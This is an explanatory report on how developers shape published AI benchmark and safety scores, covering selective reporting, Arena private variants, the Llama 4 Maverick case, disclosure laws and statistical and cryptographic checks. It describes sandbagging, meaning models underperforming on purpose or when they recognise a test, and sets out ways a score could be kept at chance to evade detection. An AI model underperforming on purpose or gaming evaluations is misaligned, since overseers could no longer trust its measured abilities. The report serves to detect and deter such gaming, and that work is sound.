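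Outsiders can try a weaker version of this method with public data. Sheahan and Carroll used five OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In 95% of cases, the estimated rate of misbehaviour was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in these old chats. An independent tester could use this method to check a published safety score, because it requires access to the model but not to the developer's private logs.

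For still rarer failures, researchers make the behaviour more common and then adjust the estimate to account for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. Suppose 10 of 100 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those responses. The estimated rate for the original model is then 10% divided by 10,000, or 0.001%. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 responses to produce one example. This calculation applies to one query at a time, and altering the internal activity requires access to the model itself.

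*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and responses, and as few as 200 responses can be enough. RARETRAP starts with random prompts, keeps the tenth with the longest answers, and generates similar prompts that produce answers at least as long. It then repeats this with a higher threshold. If two rounds each keep one tenth, and 30% of the answers in the last group are longer than the target length, the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

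Eshra and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how often failures happen in use. A random procedure assembles the prompts from fragments of words, so they may look nothing like what people write. The search also relies on intermediate steps, such as answers that get gradually longer. A model with a precise trigger may provide none, because its answers can stay normal until the whole trigger is present.

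## How developers' choices shape the scores they publish

Developers decide what to test and how to average the results, and some of these choices can hide even a failure that happens every time. The published numbers can all be correct, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the failure.

### The choices behind an average

Training usually produces several versions of a model, and the one that does best on a test may not be the one customers get. Suppose version A scores 90% on a chat test and 70% on a coding test, while version B scores 75% and 85%. The developer can publish A's chat score and B's coding score, 90% and 85%, although neither version achieved both.

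Developers also choose which benchmarks to report and how much of each to run. Running only the cheapest tasks saves money, but it inflates the score if those tasks are also the easiest. The choice of benchmark can also distort safety claims. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A developer that reports mainly such benchmarks can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

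A score that combines several tests depends on how they are weighted. AgentBench, a set of eight tests for AI agents, weights each test by the inverse of the average score that all models got on it. A point on a test where models average 5% therefore counts ten times as much as a point on a test where they average 50%. This stops the easy tests from dominating the combined score, but it gives a large advantage to a model that is good at one hard test.

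The same model can also get very different scores on the same items, depending on how hard the tester tries to draw out its ability. A tester can allow long reasoning, good tools and many tries, or use a bare prompt and accept the first answer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that two methods can reach the same accuracy while one uses a thousand times as much text as the other. Readers can't see that difference from the accuracy alone.

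Finally, developers decide which categories to report separately and which to merge.

### A category that always fails

In a hypothetical safety test, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and passes each one it refuses. Seven categories have 140 requests each, and an eighth has 20 requests about nerve agents. The model refuses 136 requests in six of the large categories and 134 in the seventh, but it answers every request about nerve agents. It refuses 950 requests in total, so its score is 95%.

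The developer could publish any of these figures, and all of them would be true:

| Published figure | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of all 1,000 requests refused | 95.0% |
| Average of the eight category scores | 84.8% |
| Average of seven category scores, with nerve agents merged into a large category | 95.2% |
| Share refused, leaving out nerve agents | 96.9% |
| Nerve agents alone | 0.0% |

The merger raises the average of the category scores by more than ten points without changing any marks. The merged category has 136 refusals out of 160, or 85%, which is the lowest score of the seven but doesn't look like a total failure on anything.

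A reader who sees only the 95% score knows that the model failed 50 items. If the failures were spread evenly, one of them would be about nerve agents. But the model could have failed every item in any category with 50 items or fewer. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averages over unbalanced test sets hid weaknesses in the smaller subject areas.

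If the developer published the overall score and the scores for the seven large categories, readers could find the failure by subtraction. Those seven categories contain all 950 refusals, so the eighth has none. A developer that wants to hide the eighth category's score therefore has to merge that category with another or leave out other scores as well.

### Looking strong and looking weak

Developers want high scores in coding and mathematics because they attract customers. On tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a low score can be more convenient, since a high one may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. The same testing choices can raise or lower a score. A tester who wants a low score can limit the model's reasoning, withhold tools, or count refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench more than halved when Vals AI counted refusals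 as failures.

In the documented cases, developers were trying to make their models look strong, and Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest example. Branford and Kraft also describe OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI, the company that created the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and the two companies kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on it. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. None of this proves that the score was inflated, but readers who didn't know about the funding couldn't take the conflict of interest into account.

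There seems to be no comparable public case of a developer deliberately making a model look weak on a dangerous ability. It is technically possible, since researchers have trained models to underperform on tests in sandbagging experiments. It would also be harder to discover than an inflated score. Outsiders can expose an inflated coding score by running the public model and scoring lower, but to expose a deflated weapons score they would need the test, which is often private, and better testing methods than the developer used. Developers also don't always have a strong incentive to hide dangerous abilities, because some of them help to sell a model. OpenAI, for example, put GPT-6 Astra's perfect score for exploiting software flaws on its launch page.

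Most selective reporting probably doesn't require bad intent. Developers have to pick one version to release, shorten their tables and skip some expensive tests. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove, and argue that practices that are each defensible can still do harm together. Proof of intent usually has to come from outside the scores, such as from an insider. Whatever the intent, an omitted result leaves the same gap for someone trying to reconstruct a model's behaviour.

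### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates a score for each model from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing under false names. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found no such models from academic labs.

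Variant selection means testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best-scoring one. It raises published scores for two reasons. Some versions really are more popular with the site's voters than others. Every score also depends partly on luck, and the version with the highest score has probably had better luck than average. This second effect occurs even if all the versions are equally good.

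Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena correctly objected in *Our Response* that the identical copies had overlapping error ranges, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer that can discard its lower scores benefits from this noise. If the reported ranges are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a typical error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. With more votes, the errors and the advantage both shrink. Arena estimates this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

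The simulations by Singh and colleagues are less convincing than their experiment. Their summary says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but the main text says that 20 variants add about 50. Arena points out that such results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replies that it published the policy in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this and say they became interested in the site's practices when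 one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few comparisons.

In an early reply, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the version a company released. The programmer Simon Willison answered that this missed the main problem, because a company could still test dozens of versions and release the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every private result permanently and to limit each company to a few variants, such as three at a time. Arena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had another 2,000 votes. New votes remove the luck from a score, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions the company rejected, a number they could use to try to correct for the selection statistically.

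Private testing also gives companies data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a similar test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. As Arena notes, ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model, so the gain with human voters might differ. Even so, a high Arena score may partly reflect training on the kinds of prompts that Arena users write.

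### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1,417 for its Maverick model, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers soon noticed that the version on Arena differed from the downloadable one. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had correctly labelled the Arena version "experimental" and described it as optimised for conversation, but had not made clear that the score didn't apply to the public model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

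Meta replied that it experimented with many versions, and heise online found that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised ones. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that he blamed the public model's uneven quality on cloud services that had not yet set it up properly.

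Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, gave a different account when leaving the company. He told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This is the strongest public evidence of intent in any of these cases. But LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his remark is not a first-hand account of how the team chose the scores. He was also leaving after disagreements with the company's leadership.

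If the account is right, Llama 4's published scores come from more than one model. Methods such as BenchPress assume a single model, so they would predict missing scores for a combination of models that nobody can download. The error would not be visible in any single score.

### Reports on chemical and biological tests

A developer can also shape what readers conclude from a score by leaving out details of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked how each report described its chemical and biological benchmarks against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge such a test. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled the disagreements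 and sent their judgments to the companies for comment. McCaslin had led the work on STREAM. The checklist came out after the three reports, so the companies could not have followed it.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion fully or in part, but this count combines the best parts of all three. Gemini's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. No report gave an example question, fully explained how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The researchers chose companies that were unusually open, so reports from other developers at the time were probably worse. The comparison can't show how much reports have improved since.

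The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, a nine-point gain in a potentially dangerous ability that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder one only afterwards, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose the format to hide anything.

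Gemini's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made the improvement look modest. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the same Gemini scores were higher than the experts' on three of the six tests and about level on the other three. The virology comparison is too favourable to Gemini because the experts took the harder version of that test.

### Partial tests and missing details

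Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their study after finding two scores that differed by about ten points on the same coding benchmark, for what was supposedly the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which to cite. The testers had used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task.

They then examined twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older tests such as MMLU. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 point for disclosure in each of up to five areas: the exact benchmark and subset, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the types of failure. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the papers on older tests. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models.

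Most of the gap between the agent papers and those on older tests comes from costs and from vague descriptions of the benchmark version and subset. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the agent papers score lower partly because they have to describe a scaffold, which the older tests don't use, but this is inconsistent with their figures, since the agent average would be 0.36 without the scaffold area.

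They also describe "silent subsetting", in which researchers run part of a benchmark and report the result as if it covered the whole. SWE-bench, which tests software repair, has 2,294 tasks, and running all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. If a tester ran a random 200 and the model passed half, the score would usually be within about seven points of the full result. But a reader who believed the score covered the whole test would infer 1,147 passes instead of 100 and expect an error of only about two points. If the tester picked the 200 tasks for convenience, the error could be much larger.

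The audit includes no count of how many of the twelve papers did this, so it can't show how common the practice is. Seven of the eight agent papers got only half marks for identifying the benchmark, often because they didn't clearly state the version or the number of items. The auditor found many omissions but no false statements. The averages are rough because they come from only twelve papers and one auditor. They also describe papers by benchmark creators, whose habits may differ from those of companies releasing a model.

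### When a missing score is a bad sign

The possible reasons for a missing score determine whether readers should assume the worst about it. Suppose developers' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every developer knows its own score, publishing is free and nobody can lie. If readers assume that a silent developer scored 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so every developer above 25 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and in these conditions readers are right to assume that a silent developer got the worst possible score.

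Even a modest drawback to publishing keeps the lowest-scoring developers silent. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, developers that scored below 20 will stay silent, and readers should expect them to average 10. A developer that scored 19 would gain only nine points in readers' estimation by publishing, which is less than the 10 it would lose.

A missing score tells a reader even less when some developers never ran the test. Suppose publishing is free again, but a quarter of developers didn't run the test, for reasons unrelated to their models' ability. Those that did run it will now stay silent if they scored below 33. Half of the silent developers are then hiding a poor result, and the rest have no result to publish. Including what the untested models would have scored, the silent group averages 33, so a reader who assumed a score of zero would usually be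 wrong.

A missing score is most suspicious when the developer almost certainly has the result. A company that reported a cheap, standard test for its last three models but not for the fourth probably still ran it. Unpublished scores for private variants on Arena are also suspicious, because they already exist and would take almost no effort to publish. By contrast, the missing OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's comparison table has an ordinary explanation, because Anthropic had run a modified version of the test.

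For dangerous abilities, unlike for other abilities, a missing score suggests a high result, because that is the result a developer would rather not publish. But a developer may also keep the details secret for security reasons, which makes a missing score much weaker evidence.

### What developers have to publish

No general rule requires developers to publish every benchmark they run. *California SB 53* (2025) imposes the most specific publication duties in force in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

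When one of these large developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a chemical weapons attack. This duty therefore doesn't cover ordinary coding or mathematics scores. Even for weapons tests, the law requires a summary and doesn't mention item counts, category scores or item-level records.

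To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, developers may also redact what they publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers send a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, and the state's public-records law doesn't cover those summaries.

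The developer of the hypothetical model that answers every request about nerve agents could try to summarise its test as "95% refused". California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban might apply if the developer knew about the nerve-agent category and merged it with others to hide the failure, but the law doesn't specify when a true average becomes misleading.

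New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same transparency reports as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers don't yet have to comply (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The European Union's rules give regulators more information than the public. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies provide technical documentation on request to the AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models. The code recommends publishing this documentation but doesn't require it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For the most capable models, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for a public summary of the risk report only if needed to assess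 or reduce serious risks, and lets companies remove sensitive details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information and get access to models for testing, though it prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies that give it incomplete or misleading information face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The office could therefore ask for the category scores behind a 95% average or run the test itself, but outside readers would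 still have only the average.

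## Testing published scores for signs of shaping

Outside readers who have only an average can still look for signs that a developer shaped it, which means choosing or adjusting what the average measures so that it misleads. Arithmetic consistency checks can't reveal shaping, so readers use statistical tests to look for scores that would be unlikely without it. These tests sometimes give grounds for suspicion, but honest developers can fail them, and developers who shape their scores carefully can pass.

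### How many private tries a lead could survive

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, treat a model's published lead over a rival as the best of k private tries. They ask how large k could be before the lead stopped being good evidence that the developer has a better model.

One test for shaping measures a model's lead over its rival in standard errors. If a developer tests one model, and it is no better than the rival, luck will produce a lead above 1.64 standard errors only 5% of the time. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. The probability of getting a lead that large by luck is 0.45% for a single try and 1 − 0.9955ᵏ for the best of k independent tries. This probability is below 5% for 11 tries but reaches 11.5% for 27, the number of private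 variants that researchers traced to Meta before the release of Llama 4.

A developer's variants aren't independent, however. They tend to pass and fail the same questions, so a favourable set of questions raises all their scores together, and each extra variant adds less chance of a lucky result. Identical variants add none. Yang and Chen describe this similarity by ρ, the correlation between the variants' scores. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, they divide each variant's lead into a part G that all the variants share and a separate part with standard deviation √(1 − ρ). If none of the variants is better than the rival, the chance that the best lead exceeds m is at most the average, over the possible values of G, of

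1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))ᵏ,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The k-th power is the chance that all k leads stay below m.

For each assumed minimum ρ, the formula gives the largest k at which the lead still passes. Plotting k against ρ gives what Yang and Chen call a sensitivity curve. These are four points from their results:

| Minimum correlation between variants | Lead needed after 27 tries, in standard errors | Independent tries with the same effect as 27 variants | Tries the top model's lead could survive |
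|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 | 30 |

So 27 variants can have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent tries. The last column comes from a stricter version of the test that also allows for errors in the estimated inputs, so its first two entries are below the 11 independent tries in the simple calculation.

Nearly every honest developer on this leaderboard would fail the test. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, and in 391 of them the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Failing therefore means the lead is weak evidence of a better model, but it gives no reason to suspect hidden variants. A few leads are convincing. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-ranked model's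 lead of 3.01 standard errors passed every version of the test at 27 tries and a correlation of 0.56.

The result also depends on a correlation that outsiders can't measure, because they never see the rejected variants. Even someone who had them would have to decide which correlation to use. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. The correlation between variants was 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the average score over the tests, which leaderboards use to rank models. GSM8K has 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, so its score is much noisier and accounts for 91% of the chance variation in the average. When Yang and Chen assumed that MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, were a random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92. The top model's lead would survive 27 tries if the correlation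 were 0.92, but not if it were 0.46.

Nobody can calculate from the lead how many variants the developer tried (k), because the lead also depends on how much better the model really is and how similar the variants were. A lead of 2.61 standard errors could come from one excellent model or from the luckiest of 27 ordinary ones. If the variants are identical, one try and a thousand tries produce the same range of leads, so even unlimited data couldn't distinguish the two cases.

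The curve also assumes that the developer chose its variants before seeing any results. If it used each result to design the next variant, the calculation no longer gives a guarantee.

### Comparing reported benchmarks with the rest

If developers often report or train for benchmarks selectively, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they report than on those they don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested for this difference. Most of the researchers work at Epoch AI. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of them, and its models are among those tested.

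They first put models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. This resembles item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item.

The researchers labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. Because benchmarks without this label tended to be newer and harder, they kept only those from 2024 or later in both groups. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences this large fairly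 often. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no significant evidence of shaping.

But the test could have missed a substantial effect. If differences between random groups follow a bell curve around zero, and the p-values count only differences in the expected direction, a p-value of 0.22 at 0.12 units implies a standard deviation of about 0.16. A difference would have to reach about 0.26 units, or nearly six months of progress, to be significant at the 5% level. The true effect would have to be about 0.39 units, or eight months, for the test to detect it four times out of five. (If the p-values count differences in both directions, these thresholds are about a quarter lower.) The ten strongest models were within roughly 0.2 units of one another, so the test could easily miss enough shaping to move a model from tenth place to first.

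A single developer's shaping would be even harder to detect, because the test averages over all the models. If a developer responsible for a tenth of the models inflated its scores by a year of progress, the average difference would rise by only 0.055 units. Epoch AI runs three of the nine optimised-for benchmarks itself, so selective reporting couldn't affect those scores, although training aimed at the benchmarks could still raise them.

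An honest developer can fail this test by specialising. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A company may concentrate on coding because its customers want it, and report coding benchmarks for the same reason. Its models will then look stronger on the benchmarks it reports than on others.

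A more direct test would check whether bad results go missing more often than good ones. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) did this for the computing costs of AI methods in science. In a sample of 1,122 cases, it found no detectable connection between whether a cost figure was available and whether the AI method beat the alternative (p = 0.81). The researchers could check this because they knew how well each method performed even when its cost was missing. When a benchmark score is missing, the result itself is unknown, so someone would have to run the benchmark before making the comparison.

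### Scores below chance

Suppose a model scores 15% on 200 questions with four options each. Guessing gives 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 3 points. The score is 3.3 standard errors below chance, and a model that only guessed would score this low about once in 2,400 tests.

One explanation is that the model recognised some of the right answers and avoided them. If it avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the rest, it must have known about 80 answers, because guessing on the other 120 would give the 30 correct answers it got. If it had given the answers it knew, it would have scored about 55%. In this case, a single published score can give an estimate of hidden capability.

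The estimate assumes that the model guessed on the other questions and that the grader read its answers correctly. An honest developer would get the same 15% if its model guessed on 120 questions and either refused the other 80 or gave answers to them that the grader couldn't read. Unreadable answers can change a score substantially. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed Llama model on MMLU questions, and it scored 51.4%, or 57.4% if they left out the answers that their software couldn't read. A model that always picks option A would also score 15% if A were right on only 30 of the 200 questions.

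Psychologists use the same test on people who may be faking memory loss or impaired senses. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40% to 60% of fakers and correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. Many of the fakers it misses deliberately mix right and wrong answers to keep their score near chance. In the paper's own experiment, 73 people used this strategy while pretending to be colour-blind. In the standard version of the test, their total scores did not help identify them, but the order of their answers helped a little, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often. A developer could avoid that mistake by using a random number generator.

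Language models told to underperform may not score below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave this instruction to three small models in four subjects of MMLU-Pro, with 500 ten-option questions in each. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, above the chance level of 10%. Two models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose options E and F for 58% of its answers, whether or not they were right. When Cacioli instead asked for the least likely answer, Qwen-2.5-7B scored as low as 2.4%. So at least some of these models could avoid right answers but didn't take "deliberately underperform" to mean that, though larger models might.

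A careful developer could easily keep the score at chance. The model that knows 80 answers could give 20 of them correctly, get the other 60 wrong and guess on the remaining 120 questions. It would average 50 correct answers out of 200, or 25%, the same as guessing on every question. Most shaping wouldn't bring a score close to chance, so this test wouldn't detect a developer lowering a score from 70% to 60% or raising it from 60% to 70%.

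### Results that don't fit the usual pattern

Readers can also compare a published score with BenchPress's prediction. The range that should contain 90% of true scores is about 27 points wide, so a developer could often add ten points to a score and stay within it. Even if no scores are inflated, about one in ten will fall outside the range, or about four in a release with 40 scores. Specialised models' scores fall outside it more often. The range is also based on published scores, so if most developers inflate their scores on a benchmark in the same way, inflated scores will look normal.

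Outsiders with item-level results can make a finer check. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an unusual record even if its total is ordinary. Suppose item response theory gives a model a 95% chance of passing one question and a 5% chance of passing another. The chance of passing only the easy one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance of passing only the hard one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, though both results give a score of one out of two. A common statistic for this, called l_z, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the model's actual results, subtracts the total expected at its ability, and divides by the standard deviation of that total. A very low value means the pattern of passes and failures is unlikely for a model of that ability.

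Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested for shaping on HarmBench, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They made models look safer than usual with a prompt that said they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received the prompt on every item, and others only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The detection test flagged 90% of runs where the extra caution applied to one category and 97% where it depended on the phrase, but only 35% where it applied to every item, because a model that is more cautious on every item looks much like a naturally stricter one. Comparing a model's result on 40 items with its earlier ability estimate identified 84% of the runs with extra caution on every item.

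The researchers set the threshold so that one honest model in ten would fail. If 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious, the test would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten honest ones, so about two thirds of the flagged models would be honest. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) reports that weak models are particularly likely to have strange patterns without shaping.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that the method would catch a model trained to evade it. A developer may be able to evade it without such training, by testing a weaker model and publishing the results under the stronger one's name. The pattern of passes and failures would look natural because a real model produced it.

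### Running the test again

Independent testers can test the released model themselves instead of relying on the developer's numbers, as they did with Llama 4 Maverick. Their tests can also fill in missing scores and category results, such as the nerve agent failures hidden in a 95% average.

Testers need to know that they are running the same model that produced the published score. Online services can change a model without changing its name, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest checking its answers against stored ones. They collected new answers to 500 items from each of 16 online models, 14 of them distinct, and correctly identified 13 of the 14. The check shows whether a model still behaves as it did when the stored answers were collected, but it can't show that a developer used the same model for a score published before then.

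If a developer chose a variant that happened to suit those 500 questions, or trained it on them, the variant will do well again when testers rerun them. Testers need new questions of the same kind to remove either advantage, and they can't rerun a company's internal tests. Even on new questions, a model that recognises a test and underperforms may do the same for an independent tester.

### Registering the test in advance

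A developer could instead publish its testing plan before seeing any results. The plan would include the benchmarks, settings, categories, number of variants and method for combining the results. If the hypothetical developer had registered its eight categories of harmful requests, it couldn't have merged nerve agents into another category without readers noticing. A missing score would also be much more suspicious, because readers would know the developer had intended to publish it.

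Registration can also commit a developer to an interpretation. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers register the kind of evidence that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Cacioli had registered that the idea would pass only if at least 3 of the 12 scores fell significantly below chance, so when none did, the failure was clear.

A developer can run the tests privately and then register a plan that suits the results. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of candidate models and a record of how the developer chose them before seeing benchmark results, though they note that a declared number doesn't prove the developer followed the procedure. An honest developer may also have to change its plan if a test turns out to be broken, as Anthropic did when it dropped 34 tasks from ProgramBench. Registration also can't reveal behaviour that the planned tests don't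 measure.

### Proving which model produced a score

Cryptography can link a score to a particular model without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights, and can't later substitute different weights that match it. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof that a model with those weights gives the stated score on the stated questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the test. South, Camuto and colleagues demonstrated such proofs on a range of models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024).

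The commitment is essential. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks' lending models, acknowledges that its current version shows only that some set of weights produced the reported figure. An examiner can't separately check that these are the weights the bank disclosed.

These proofs are still slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B with an existing system, zkLLM. At one run per question, proving an MMLU score would take about 63 days on the same hardware, and tasks with long answers would take far longer. The paper proposes a faster method that checks values along a path through the network and takes about 12 milliseconds to verify. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still considers full proofs for models with tens of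 billions of parameters to require too much computation to be practical.

Secure hardware is a more practical alternative. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test into a protected part of a computer. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the model, the test and the result. Customers can later check that their answers come from the same model, which would reveal a switch like the one between the two versions of Llama 4.

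Their prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers expect newer hardware to reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, Amazon. Because of memory limits, the researchers tested a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on the MMLU questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. If a developer released the uncompressed model, a genuine signed score for the compressed one could still mislead users.

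Neither kind of proof prevents a developer from testing 27 variants, obtaining a valid proof for each and publishing only the best. The proof would also be valid if the model had trained on the questions or deliberately failed them. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the test program outputs a single aggregate result, so the hardware would certify the hypothetical model's 95% refusal rate without revealing that the model answered every request about nerve agents. To reveal that failure, the auditor would have to write the test program to output category scores or the item-level record as well.
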